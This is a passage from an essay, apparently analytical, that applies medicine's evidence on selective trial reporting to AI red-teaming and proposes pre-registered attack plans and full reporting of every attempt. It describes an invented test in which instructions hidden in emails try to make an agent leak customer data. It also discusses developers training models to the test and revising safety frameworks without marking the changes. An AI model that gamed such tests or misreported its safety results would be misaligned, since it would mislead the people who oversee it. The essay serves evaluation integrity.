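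The journals also made the drugs look stronger. Turner's team expressed each drug's advantage over placebo as an effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' average results divided by the spread in patients' results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, an inflation of about a third. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. Every drug still beat placebo when the team pooled all of that drug's trials, so the journals exaggerated a real benefit.

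Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. For switched outcomes, some evidence suggests that editors are not the main cause. In *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, Hopewell, Witt and colleagues (2018) surveyed authors of trials published in 18 leading journals. Of the 258 who replied, eight said that an editor or reviewer had asked them to change or clarify the primary outcome, and only two of those described a real change. But fewer than a third of those surveyed replied, and all of their papers had been accepted, so the survey can't show what happened to rejected papers.

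Antidepressants may be an unusually bad case. *How long do clinical trials take to publish their results?* (2024), by the medical research organisation Cochrane, covers trials of all kinds. It combines 204 reports that followed 165,135 trials, of which 53% were published in a journal. The odds of publication were 2.69 times as high for trials with positive results as for those with negative results. If half of the negative trials were published, 73% of the positive ones would be. The campaign group TranspariMED points out that Cochrane counted only journal articles, and some of the other trials may have posted results on a registry.

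### Newer antidepressants

In a 2022 follow-up, also called *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the companies' 30 trials positive and 15 negative. All the positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Seven of the negative trials appeared as negative, and six never appeared. The other two appeared only in an article that pooled them, used a statistical method other than the planned one and highlighted a benefit.

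Journals openly reported 47% of the negative trials of the newer drugs, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Effect sizes for the newer drugs were inflated by 0.05, rather than 0.10. This inflation disappeared when the analysis included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, though this restriction favours doses that did well.

The improvement was uneven. Of seven trials of the drug vilazodone, five were negative and only the two positive ones appeared in journals, so a doctor relying on the journals would have thought the drug had never failed a trial. But the team found no selective reporting for the two newest drugs.

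Turner and colleagues think that new rules on registering trials and reporting results played a major part in the change, but they concede that lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants might have produced much of it anyway. Four drugs are too few to separate these causes.

### Protocols compared with publications

Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004), in *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, searched the files of the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg and found protocols for 274 randomised trials from 1994 and 1995. To look for switched outcomes, they took the 102 trials that had led to published articles and compared each protocol with every article published from that trial.

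Eighty-two of the trials named a primary outcome in the protocol or in an article. In 51 of them (62%), the two sources differed, and none of the articles reported the change. Some articles demoted the planned primary outcome or omitted it, while others promoted a secondary outcome or introduced one that was not in the protocol.

The 62% is a rate of undisclosed changes, not of bias. In 16 of the 51 trials the changes favoured statistically significant results, but in 14 they favoured non-significant ones. The rest were mixed or unclear. Some protocols were vague, so careless planning may explain part of the disagreement.

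The full set of 3,736 outcomes gives better evidence of bias. Chan's team checked whether each article gave enough data for another researcher to use the result. The odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for significant results as for nonsignificant ones when the outcome measured benefit, and 4.7 times as high when it measured harm. The harm estimate is based on only 18 trials and could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 12.

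The team also asked the trials' authors whether they had left any outcomes unreported. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, but the protocols and articles showed that all 42 had.

### How common switching is

Later estimates vary widely. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) collected many of them, and *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* (Kapp, Esmail and colleagues, 2022) added one from the pandemic. Much of the variation probably comes from differences in what the researchers counted and which trials they could check.

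| Trials | What the researchers counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish, approved 1994–95 | Major change to a primary outcome | 62% of 82 | Chan and colleagues |
| COVID-19 drugs | Primary outcome differs from the registry | 49% | Kapp and colleagues |
| Cancer | Switched outcomes | 18% of 216 | Prieto and colleagues |
| Stroke | Selective reporting of any outcome | 88% of 82 | Prieto and colleagues |
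| Sample from Cochrane reviews | Any risk of bias in reporting the primary outcome | 11% of 123 | Prieto and colleagues |

The low figure in the last row may not be representative. The researchers found a protocol or registry entry for only 123 of the 600 trials they started with, and authors who leave such a record may also be more careful.

The broadest review, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), covered 89 articles and estimated that, on average, 29% to 37% of studies had a changed primary outcome. A new comparison in another group of studies could be expected to find anywhere from 10% to 68%. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015), an earlier review of 27 comparisons, found a median of 31%.

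Changing an outcome can be legitimate if researchers disclose it, but they rarely do. In the 2023 review, only 4% to 19% of studies with a changed outcome disclosed a change, and in the COVID-19 trials 15% did. As in the Danish trials, not all the changes made the treatment look better. Across the articles in the 2023 review, between 49% and 66% of the changes favoured significant results.

### Who holds the full list

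All this work depended on records held by someone other than the authors. The FDA and the Danish committees received the plans before anyone knew the results, because companies and researchers needed their approval. Neither kept these records to detect selective reporting. For the older antidepressants, Turner's team got paper copies of the FDA's reviews from colleagues who had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The answers to Chan's survey suggest that asking the authors would have revealed very little.

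In red-teaming, several parties each hold part of the record. A developer has the logs of its own tests and of attacks that outsiders make through its service, which is how OpenAI could review the 325 responses that ChatGPT gave to GAO. AISI, the UK government's institute, and Gray Swan each know which tests they ran. If someone downloads an open model and attacks it on their own computer, only that person knows how many attempts failed.

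Nobody outside a developer appears to have a full list of the tests it ran on a model, let alone the plans for them. Outside critics therefore can't check how many tests the developer ran, although the developer can often check how many they ran.

A small version of Turner's study may already be possible. AISI has its own results for some models, and developers summarise those results in their system cards. Someone with access to both could compare them test by test. This would show how fairly developers report outside tests, but it would not cover tests kept inside the company.

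### Does the reporter gain from the result?

Medicine's experience applies to AI to the extent that red-teaming shares the conditions that led to selective reporting in trials. One condition is that the people reporting a result benefit from it, as drug companies do. In the Cochrane review, the odds of publication were about twice as high for trials without industry funding as for trials with it.

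Commercial interest doesn't explain switched outcomes, though. In the 2023 review, industry-funded studies were somewhat less likely than others to have a changed outcome. Jones and colleagues found nine comparisons by funding source, of which eight showed no significant relationship and one showed fewer changes in industry trials. Academics also gain from striking results, and many have no regulator checking their analysis.

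This condition holds in red-teaming for both developers and the inventors of jailbreaks. The medical evidence doesn't support exempting universities and independent testers from scrutiny just because they have nothing to sell.

In one respect, responsibility for a missing result is easier to assign in AI than in medicine. A company with an unpublished trial could say that no journal wanted it, but an AI developer publishes its own system card at whatever length it likes. If a result is missing, the developer chose to leave it out or overlooked it.

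### Do testers run more than they publish?

Researchers have measured selective reporting in medicine. They found that 31% of the older antidepressant trials never appeared in journals, and that the median Danish trial had 27 outcomes from which its investigators could choose what to report. Selective reporting is very likely in AI red-teaming too, but no one has measured it. Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, which shows that a developer can test far more than it publishes, but those tests measured popularity with users.

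The unreported part of testing could be much larger in AI because running another test costs so little. Drug companies ran between five and nine trials for each of the newer antidepressants, with about 440 patients in a typical trial. Patients, their doctors and an ethics committee also knew about every trial. In AI, one engineer can run an automated red-team test overnight, and the only record may be a log file that the company is free to delete.

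Suppose a model fails on 10% of attempts, and a developer repeats a test with 100 new prompts each time and publishes the lowest failure rate. If the developer runs six tests, about the number of trials per older antidepressant, the published rate will average about 6%. If the developer runs 100 tests, it will average about 3%.

Cheap testing also allows larger tests, which leave less room for luck. With 10,000 prompts per test, even the best of 100 tests would show a failure rate of about 9%. But a developer can still choose among different kinds of attack, judges or safeguard settings, and the differences between these are real and don't shrink as the number of prompts grows.

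### Can readers see the rest?

A doctor in 1995 couldn't find out about the missing antidepressant trials or repeat them. Readers of a system card can't see the missing tests either, but they may be able to run their own. If a model is on the market and the test prompts are public, another team can repeat the test in days. This is AI's biggest advantage over medicine in detecting selective reporting, because other people can show that a claim about a current product is false without waiting for access to the company's files.

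The advantage is limited because outsiders can't test early versions that the developer never released, or models it has withdrawn. They often don't have the prompts, and the developer may have changed the safeguards since its own test. Public access also helps little in judging whether a release was safe in the first place, since outsiders get the product only afterwards.

Switched outcomes are also harder to detect in AI because red-team reports seem to have no regular equivalent of a primary outcome. Even in medicine, few of the antidepressant articles labelled one, so Turner's team had to treat the first drug–placebo comparison in the results as primary. A system card may contain dozens of attack success rates, and unless the developer said beforehand which one would count, nobody can show that it later switched to another.

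Even when a trial names its outcome, a loose definition leaves room for selective reporting. Prieto and colleagues describe a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. Under one definition, the treatment cut the odds of bleeding by about three quarters, and under another it made almost no difference. "Harmful response" can be defined in at least as many ways as "bleeding", so a red-team plan that doesn't fix the judge's scoring rule could allow a similar range of results.

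### Is there a stable quantity to estimate?

The comparison with medicine is weakest here. A pill of a given drug in 2002 contained the same substance as one in 1992. It made sense to pool trials from different years and to say that the true average effect was nearer 0.31 than 0.41. (Antibiotics are a partial exception, because bacteria evolve resistance to them.)

Even a complete record of old red-teaming tests wouldn't give a reliable estimate of a model's present safety the way a complete record of old trials largely does for a drug. Developers replace models, change safeguards and patch known attacks. Attackers also learn from one another, so a model can become easier to break even if nobody changes it. An attack success rate that was accurate in March may be useless by September.

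Corrections also have to come sooner for AI models than they did for drugs. In the Cochrane review, the median trial took 2.1 years from completion to publication. Turner's first study appeared in 2008, up to two decades after the FDA approved the drugs, but doctors could still use the corrected figures because they were still prescribing those drugs. A study of AI models that came as late would mostly describe products that no longer exist. It could show which developers report fairly, but it would be too late for most customers.

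Averages also matter less in red-teaming than in drug trials. Turner's team studied how well antidepressants worked, and an antidepressant that fails to help one patient can still be worth prescribing. In a red-team test of 10,000 attempts, deleting one successful attack lowers the attack success rate by only 0.01 percentage points, but if the model's response to that attack contained workable weapon instructions, the developer has deleted the most important result of the test.

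A closer parallel is the reporting of side effects, where one death can matter more than the average patient's score. There is less evidence on this, but it points the same way. Articles on the Danish trials reported harms even less completely than benefits. Prieto and colleagues also cite a comparison of 110 trials with both a journal article and results in the US government's trial registry. The article and the registry gave different counts of serious adverse events for 38 trials, and the registry's count was higher in 33 of those.

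### Can full publication do harm?

Publishing the full record of a red-team test could help someone attack the model, especially if it includes the successful prompts, while publishing a failed antidepressant trial doesn't make depression harder to treat. Medicine does withhold some data to protect patients' privacy, but privacy doesn't justify a company hiding that a trial took place.

The medical studies also needed much less information than full publication would provide. Turner's team could calculate an effect size from a P value (a measure of statistical significance) and the number of patients in each group. Chan's team compared lists of outcomes. To do the same for red-teaming, a researcher would need to know which tests a developer planned, which model versions it tested, how it scored the responses, and how many attempts succeeded and failed. The researcher would not need the prompts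 or the model's answers. A detailed breakdown could still reveal to attackers which safeguards are weakest, so developers might have to delay publishing some results until they have fixed the flaws.

### What carries over

The medical percentages depend on how companies and academics ran and published trials in a particular period, so we can't infer from them that system cards inflate safety by a third or that 62% of them switch outcomes. Selective reporting in AI could be rarer or much more common.

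In medicine, people with an interest in the results reported them selectively even when a regulator had the originals. That lesson applies to red-teamers, who have similar interests, and usually no outside body holds the originals of their results. They should therefore have to show that their reports are complete. A sincere assurance isn't enough, since 42 of the 49 Danish respondents were mistaken about their own trials.

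The antidepressant study also shows that a list of tests would reveal only part of the problem. A list of trials was enough to identify the 23 of 74 that were missing from the journals. Another 11 were published as if they had succeeded, and Turner's team could detect them only because the FDA also had the original plans and its own verdicts.

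## Attack plans fixed before testing

Because the FDA held the original plans, Turner's team could show that journal articles had switched outcomes. Red-team reports rarely allow such a check. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) calls pre-registration (recording a study's plan before collecting data) "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

An attack plan is a dated document that testers write before their first attempt. In it, they commit to what they will attack, how long they will try, how they will score the responses and what result would change a decision. They may depart from the plan as long as they report what they added or changed.

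### What the plan fixes

The plan starts with the exact version of the model, its settings and its safeguards. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a template in which researchers record the full version identifier and the date of access, because a provider may change a model's behaviour without changing its name.

The testers then list their goals and the broad kinds of attack they may use, called attack families, such as typed requests or instructions hidden in documents. They also set a limit on attempts and a stopping rule. Without these, testers can get the result they want by continuing until an attack succeeds or stopping before one does.

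Attack plans need to be just as precise about the judge. If the judge is a model, the plan includes its version, its exact instructions, and a rule for responses that can't be scored. That rule can change the direction of a result. In Gringras's study, letting Gemini 3 Pro work in steps with a few simple tools lowered its score on multiple-choice safety questions by 1.6 percentage points when unreadable answers counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when those answers were excluded.

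Finally, the testers name one main measure and the result that would change a decision. They should check that the test is large enough to detect such a result. Kaur calculates that a lab needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is about 23%. A lab that did this calculation before testing would know that it would probably miss a real improvement of this size if it used AdvBench.

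Testers usually try a few things before they write a plan. Under Vaccaro's template, they also disclose these trials, including how many prompts they tried and on which models. Someone who tried fifteen prompts before settling on one has done nothing wrong, but may have picked the one that gave the result they expected.

### Planning a campaign without scripting it

Vaccaro asks for the complete text of every prompt. Before testing, testers can supply that for a fixed set of prompts, the judge's instructions and their own instructions, but not for a campaign in which each message depends on the model's last reply.

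Testers can fix a campaign's procedure and budget in advance and still choose their attacks as they go. They write down their skill level, what they know about the safeguards, which tools they may use, and whether they may restart a conversation or share notes. They also set the maximum number of attempts or hours and decide what would end the campaign early. GAO's investigators similarly improvised their messages but decided beforehand when to stop.

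If the attacker is a program, the plan lists the program's version, the models it was developed against and the number of separate runs, since each run counts as one trial.

Vaccaro allows testers to change their approach partway through if they write the rule for the change in advance. For example, a red team could commit to giving its testers more information about the safeguards if the first ten campaigns all fail. It would then report the campaigns before and after the change separately.

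### An example plan

Suppose the company with model versions A and B wants to decide whether B may send emails without a person approving each one. Its plan could be as short as this:

| Item | Plan, dated 1 March |
|---|---|
| Model | Version B, final build, default settings, with the safeguards customers will have |
| Goals | 20 pieces of private customer data that the agent must not send to an outside address |
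| Attack families | Instructions in incoming emails and their attachments |
| Budget | 60 campaigns, three per goal, of up to 50 attempts or four hours each |
| Testers | 12 specialists who run five campaigns each, on different goals, and share no notes |
| Stopping rule | A campaign ends at its first success or when its budget runs out. All 60 go ahead, whatever the early results |
| Judge | A program that checks whether private data reached the outside address |
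| Main measure | Share of campaigns that succeed |
| Decision | No successes: B may send emails unapproved. One to five: a person approves each email. Six or more: the company delays the release |
| Further work | One week of unrestricted attacks afterwards, reported separately |

Anyone can examine the decision rule before the test. If the 60 campaigns are independent, an agent with a 5% chance of failing each one has about a 5% chance of a clean result (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046), and an agent with a 1% chance of failing each one has a 55% chance. Each tester runs five campaigns, so the campaigns won't be fully independent, and the first agent's chance of a clean result is probably higher than 5%. If managers think the rule is too strict, they should change it before the test, while nobody knows how the change would affect the result.

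Suppose the testers later have to depart from the plan. They could declare it like this:

> *Deviation 1.* On 12 March, after 41 campaigns, the testers noticed that the judge was counting account numbers the agent had made up. The team changed the judge to count only real customer data and rescored the earlier campaigns. It knew the results so far when it made the change. Successes were 6 of 60 under the original rule and 4 of 60 under the new one.

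The change is reasonable because an invented account number exposes nobody's data. It also changes the outcome from a delayed release to a release with human approval. The plan and this note let readers debate whether the company should have run new campaigns before relying on the new rule. Otherwise, they would see only that 4 of 60 campaigns succeeded.

### Registered Reports in psychology

Some evidence for fixing plans in advance comes from Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 standard papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the standard papers.

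But researchers chose which format to use. They may prefer a Registered Report when they expect a negative result that journals would otherwise reject, or when they want to recheck a doubtful finding. The samples were also selected differently. According to the preprint, *An excess of positive results*, the comparison papers came from a search of 633 journals for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis", while the Registered Reports were all those published in psychology by November 2018. Scheel and colleagues call a reduction in publication bias or false positives only "a plausible factor".

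Unpublished studies alone are unlikely to explain the gap. If 44% of standard studies also supported their first hypothesis, and all of those appeared in journals, researchers would have to publish only about one in 30 of the rest for the share of supportive results in print to reach 96%. It seems more likely that several things contribute, including flexible analysis and differences in the hypotheses people choose to test.

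The comparison also can't separate the effect of the plan from the effect of the journal's promise to publish. Vaccaro cites other studies that found smaller effects and more null results in preregistered research, but there, too, researchers usually decide whether to preregister. A red team that copied only the plan might get much less benefit than these figures suggest, because it could still withhold an unwelcome result.

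### What happened when nobody enforced the plans

By 2015, medicine had long required researchers to register trials and their outcomes in advance. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked whether published reports followed those plans. They compared all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 with the protocols or registry entries from before the trials began. They accepted any change that a report's authors had declared.

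The trials had 915 planned outcomes, 386 of which never appeared in the reports. The researchers also added 365 outcomes without saying they were new. (An earlier count, in a comment under a blog post by Mahtani and Goldacre, was 357.) In all, 58 of the 67 trials had undeclared discrepancies.

The totals depend partly on how the team counted. It counted a measure taken at several time points as several outcomes, so one trial that followed patients' symptoms for two years accounted for 21 of the additions. That trial's researchers objected. The team used this rule because researchers who measure depression six times can report only the most favorable result, but the totals would be lower under another rule. The choice of rule has less effect on the finding that 13 of the 67 trials failed to report at least one planned primary outcome.

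Goldacre's team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 letters they received. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. The *Annals of Internal Medicine* and the *BMJ* published all of theirs online. The *BMJ* also issued a formal correction to one trial report, which the team praised on the COMPare blog as "best practice".

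Some editors did not see checking as their responsibility. The *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare an article with its protocol, a task that took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial. It also said it lacked space for every planned outcome, although the reports of its 22 trials included 63 extra outcomes that were not declared as additions. Editors at *Annals* wrote that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". They were right that a plan can be wrong, but Goldacre's team had asked only that authors declare their changes.

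In a companion paper, also titled *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from 20 groups of authors and found inaccurate or problematic statements in nearly all of them. The team was judging replies to its own criticism, so its judgment isn't neutral, but it published the correspondence for others to check. Some authors asked readers to trust that they had not meant to manipulate anything. Others pointed to plans that the public couldn't see, or had registered different outcomes in different places.

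One trial group argued that it had fixed its outcomes before anyone knew which patients had received which treatment. This is a better defence than the team allowed against the charge of choosing outcomes by their results, but the group should still have declared the changes. Red-teamers see each response as it arrives, so they can't use this defence and have to finish the attack plan before the first attempt.

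COMPare suggests that a red-team plan will do little to prevent selective reporting unless someone is responsible for comparing it with the published report. A one-page plan with one main measure would at least make the comparison quick.

### Preregistered experiments on AI

Vaccaro uses an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it, to show how much freedom researchers have. The experiment combined nine models with different prompts, questions and rules for handling outliers, which gave 2,430 defensible ways to run the same study. Some produced a stronger effect than is typical in humans, some no effect, and some the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as a robustness check.

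Vaccaro quotes other researchers who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, presumably because anyone can repeat it. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easier to search for a welcome result, and that publishing the final code doesn't reveal the search. This reply is even stronger for red-teaming because outsiders often can't repeat the test.

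Researchers using the template confirm that they have not started collecting data, but Vaccaro acknowledges that nobody can verify this. Someone could run an experiment overnight and register it in the morning. The paper proposes the template but doesn't test whether it reduces selective reporting.

Gringras's study gives a better idea of what happens when someone tries to follow a plan. Gringras tested whether models' safety scores change when developers wrap the models in scaffolds, programs that direct a model's work, for example by splitting a task into parts. The study ran six models on four benchmarks, both directly and in three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 scored responses. The benchmarks covered bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. They used ordinary questions, mostly multiple-choice, rather than attacks.

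Gringras had registered the hypotheses, the scoring rules and a margin of two percentage points within which a difference would count as negligible. One scaffold, which split each question among several calls to the model, lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. The other two lowered it by 0.8 points each. Those small differences were statistically significant, so an author without a registered margin could have presented them as either dangerous or negligible. Gringras had also registered a prediction for each of the four benchmarks, and the data confirmed only one. Without the registration, an author could easily have rewritten the other three to fit the results.

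The study departed from its plan many times. Gringras added a sixth model, changed the main statistical method and set the wrong length limit for some responses. The questions registered as a test of flattery turned out to be factual questions about AI, so Gringras added suitable ones in an addendum and kept the originals as a comparison. The paper lists most of these changes beside the registered plan in a table, a format red teams could copy.

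The departure with the largest effect was a change of judge. Gringras had registered an AI model to judge refusals, but an earlier version of the paper used a program that looked for keywords. The two methods agreed only modestly better than chance. Compared with the registered judge, the keyword program created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. In one, a 14.2-point fall for the model DeepSeek became a 3.6-point rise. In another, the rate at which information leaked between parts of a scaffold dropped from 39.3% to 4.4%.

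Gringras used another judge despite the registration, but the registered plan gave Gringras and readers a fixed choice to return to. This mattered because both judges could have seemed reasonable. A plan also can't remove every source of bias. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested. Leaving Opus out reduced the 7.3-point effect to 5.6 points.

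### Plans that change without notice

Even a good plan is of little use if its owner can change it without disclosing the change. AI developers already publish something like standing plans in their safety frameworks, which set out what dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) examined how openly developers change these documents.

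Zhu compared successive versions and looked for material changes, such as a different threshold or a weaker obligation. Eight of the revisions came with a changelog or announcement but no marked-up text, and they contained 392 material changes. The changelogs and announcements failed to identify 64% of these changes under Zhu's strict standard, which doesn't count mentioning the general kind of change without its direction or substance. Under a lenient standard that does count such mentions, the figure was 30%.

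Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold partly as progress at twice the 2020–2024 pace. The new version referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". Across the eight revisions, developers failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. Zhu doesn't infer that the developers meant to hide anything.

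The 64% is a rough estimate. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. Other runs and models checked the work, but no second person coded the changes independently. When two further Claude models coded a sample of 50 items, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a developer had announced a change fully or only in part. Their strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, against Zhu's 58%. Counting whole sections instead of single commitments lowers the overall strict rate to 49%. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the developers in the study.

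Red teams could easily keep every dated version of their attack plans and mark the differences. Anthropic published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for some revisions. Zhu checked one of these and found that it showed all five material changes, while the prose accounts published with it left out two.

### Attackers follow no plan

An attack plan fixed before testing can still let testers make any move they like within a budget. It limits their freedom to decide afterwards how many campaigns to count or what qualified as a success. The plan should not rely on fixed prompts, because real attackers do whatever works and a scripted test will miss things.

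Fixing the list of attack families in advance is harder to defend. If someone publishes a new kind of attack during the test, the plan may exclude an attack that customers should worry about. Testers can reduce this problem by allowing any method that becomes public before a set date. Even then, the company should claim the result only for attackers with the skills, access and time that the plan describes.

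### Plans suppress discovery

Vaccaro considers the worry that preregistration would discourage people from following up surprises. The usual answer is to label exploratory work and keep it separate from the planned test. A red team can look for new weaknesses for as long as it likes. If it finds one and wants to know how often the failure happens, it can write a plan and run new campaigns. It shouldn't wait for those results before reporting a dangerous flaw to the developer.

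Planned campaigns take time away from exploring. Developers testing an early snapshot mainly want to find flaws, so most of the time should probably go to exploration. Plans matter most for tests that will support a release decision or a published rate.

### A known plan lets developers train to the test

The most serious of the three objections is that a developer that sees the exact prompts in advance can train the model to refuse them and leave similar requests unprotected. Telling the developer the general subject does no harm, since training a model to resist requests for weapons is part of the purpose of testing. The goals, the prompts and the details of the attacks should stay secret until the testers have finished.

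Testers can keep a plan private and still prove later that they had it before testing. They run the plan through a standard function that produces a short string of characters, called a hash, and publish the hash with a date. Changing one word of the plan would change the hash, so anyone who later receives the plan can check that it is the original. If the prompts are too dangerous to publish, the testers can hash them separately and show them only to an auditor.

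Sealing a plan works best when the testers are outsiders. Inside a company, the people who train the model may work beside the people who test it, and publishing a hash of the plan does not separate the two groups. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep sets of test prompts under controlled access.

A dated hash also can't prove that nobody ran the test earlier. The developer can check its logs for attempts that outside testers made before that date. When it tests its own model, it could seal the plan before it finishes training the version to be tested, which would at least rule out earlier tests of that version. A tester could also seal ten plans and reveal only the one that gave a welcome result, so someone outside the team, such as a registry, needs to know how many plans the team sealed.

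## Reporting every attempt and every test

A team can follow its attack plan and still publish only the results it likes. Full-denominator disclosure is meant to prevent this by having testers report everything that could have counted as a success, whatever the outcome, at four levels.

| Level | What the testers disclose | What they could otherwise hide |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts within a goal | Every try at each goal | That a success took 300 tries |
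| Goals within a test | Every goal, including any they dropped | Goals they called badly worded after the model failed on them |
| Tests of a model version | Every test, including abandoned ones | Four failed tests behind one clean result |
| Versions tested before release | Every version of the model and its safeguards | That the released version was the luckiest of many |

A report can be complete at one level and selective at the next. If a developer publishes all 100 attempts from one clean test but leaves out the four other tests it ran, its report is complete at the first two levels, yet its customers will still misjudge the model.

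### A flow diagram for a red-team test

Medicine has had a standard format for this kind of accounting since 1996, called CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials). The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has a 30-item checklist and a diagram that follows patients through enrolment, allocation to a treatment, follow-up and analysis. For each treatment group, researchers state how many patients they assigned, treated and analysed, and why they lost or excluded the others. If 200 patients started and only 150 appear in the result, readers can see why the other 50 are missing.

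A red team could do the same with runs. A run begins whenever a tester launches an attempt, even if it crashes and nobody ever scores it. Here is an invented example:

| Stage | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested before release | 3 | The company rejected two because they refused too many ordinary requests |
| Tests of the released version | 5 | Testers finished four and abandoned one when the attack program kept failing. The rows below follow one finished test |
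| Goals written | 56 | Testers dropped four before starting: two duplicates and two that the company's rules allow |
| Goals tested | 52 | 20 attempts planned at each, or 1,040 in all |
| Runs started | 1,090 | 1,040 planned runs and 50 repeats |
| Runs discarded | 50 | 35 lost their connection before the model answered. In 15, someone had left the safeguards off. Testers repeated all 50 |
| Responses left to score | 1,040 | |
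| Responses unscored | 40 | The judge gave no verdict on 28, and human reviewers could not agree on 12 |
| Responses scored | 1,000 | 60 successes and 940 failures. Testers reached 18 of the 52 goals |

The 6% attack success rate excludes 90 runs. Excluding the 35 that lost their connections is probably harmless, since nobody could have discarded them for their results. Another 15 deserve a closer look because the testers had seen the responses before discarding them. If six of those 15 had succeeded, but only one of the 15 repeats had, counting the original responses instead would raise the rate to 6.5%. Discarding them was still right, because they were run without the safeguards customers will have, but readers can only agree with that decision if they know about it.

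The 40 unscored responses matter more. The rate would be 5.8% if all of them were failures and 9.6% if all were successes. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to the checklist, explains that missing results can bias a trial when the reason they are missing is related to how patients responded to treatment. Authors should therefore say how they handled missing results and test how much their conclusions depend on how they did so. The same bias could easily arise in red-teaming. A long, detailed answer is probably more likely than a one-line refusal to exceed the judge's length limit, so testers shouldn't assume that unscored responses resemble the rest.

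Repeated runs can also lower a rate unfairly. Suppose the testers rerun each of the 60 successful attempts as a check and count only those that succeed again. If each has a 30% chance of succeeding a second time, about 18 will remain, and the rate will fall from 6% to 1.8%. An attack's reliability is useful to know, but testers should report it separately and keep the first valid response in the main count.

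Testers should also record how often they looked at the results before deciding to stop. In an example from the CONSORT guide, a trial team checks its data five times and applies the usual 5% significance threshold each time, which raises the chance of a false positive to about 19%.

For campaigns, the same table would count how many the testers started, abandoned, finished and won, rather than the messages inside them.

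### Did CONSORT improve reporting?

CONSORT, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, probably made trial reports modestly more complete. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. (This is a different Turner from the one who studied antidepressants.) Reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant at the strict threshold the reviewers used. None of the evaluations was a randomised experiment, so the differences may be due to stricter editors at the endorsing journals. Three of the five reviewers also led the development of CONSORT.

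Flow diagrams have often been missing from trial reports or incomplete. *Reporting of participant flow diagrams in published reports of randomized trials* (Hopewell, Hirst and colleagues, 2011) examined 469 trial reports from the second half of 2009. A diagram appeared in 62% of the reports in endorsing journals and 29% of those in other journals. Of the 236 diagrams checked in detail, only 18 were complete, and just 54% gave the number of patients in each group's main analysis. In a sample of 54 reports with incomplete diagrams, 94% gave that number somewhere in the diagram, text or tables, but finding the missing details took a median of six minutes per article.

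A later survey of dental trials, *Reporting of flow diagrams in randomised controlled trials*, found diagrams in 71% of reports in endorsing journals and 40% in others, and counted 56% of the diagrams as complete. The two surveys covered different fields and may have measured completeness differently, so the higher rate of complete diagrams doesn't necessarily mean that reporting improved.

Two groups have run randomised experiments on how to get authors to follow the checklist. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, took 24 manuscripts submitted to *BMJ Open*. For half of them, a researcher who knew CONSORT well checked eight items and sent the authors specific requests. The final versions of those manuscripts adequately reported an average of 7.0 of the eight items, compared with 5.7 for the others. The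 experiment was small, and the researchers had to estimate final scores for six manuscripts that the journal rejected.

A method that takes less work, reminding peer reviewers what to check, did not clearly improve reporting. In *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (2023), Speich, Mann and colleagues emailed reviewers a list of ten items and asked them to check that authors had covered each one. Authors adequately reported 69% of the items when reviewers got the email and 67% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. In a parallel experiment on trial protocols, the figure was 46% in both groups.

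An AI developer that adopts a reporting checklist should give someone who understands it the time to check each report and the authority to send reports back, because circulating the checklist alone is unlikely to achieve much.

### Kaur's template

Kaur proposes a 22-field template for reporting a test in which no attack succeeded, to be filled in once for each harm category and model. Most of the fields are just as useful when some attacks succeed. Kaur doesn't rank the fields. In the table below, "yes" marks a field that readers need for any result and can't work out from the others. Some fields are essential only for certain claims.

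| Field | What the tester states | Essential? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm category | The harm, and the kind of misuse it represents | Yes |
| Procedure | Fixed prompts, adaptive campaigns or something else | Yes |
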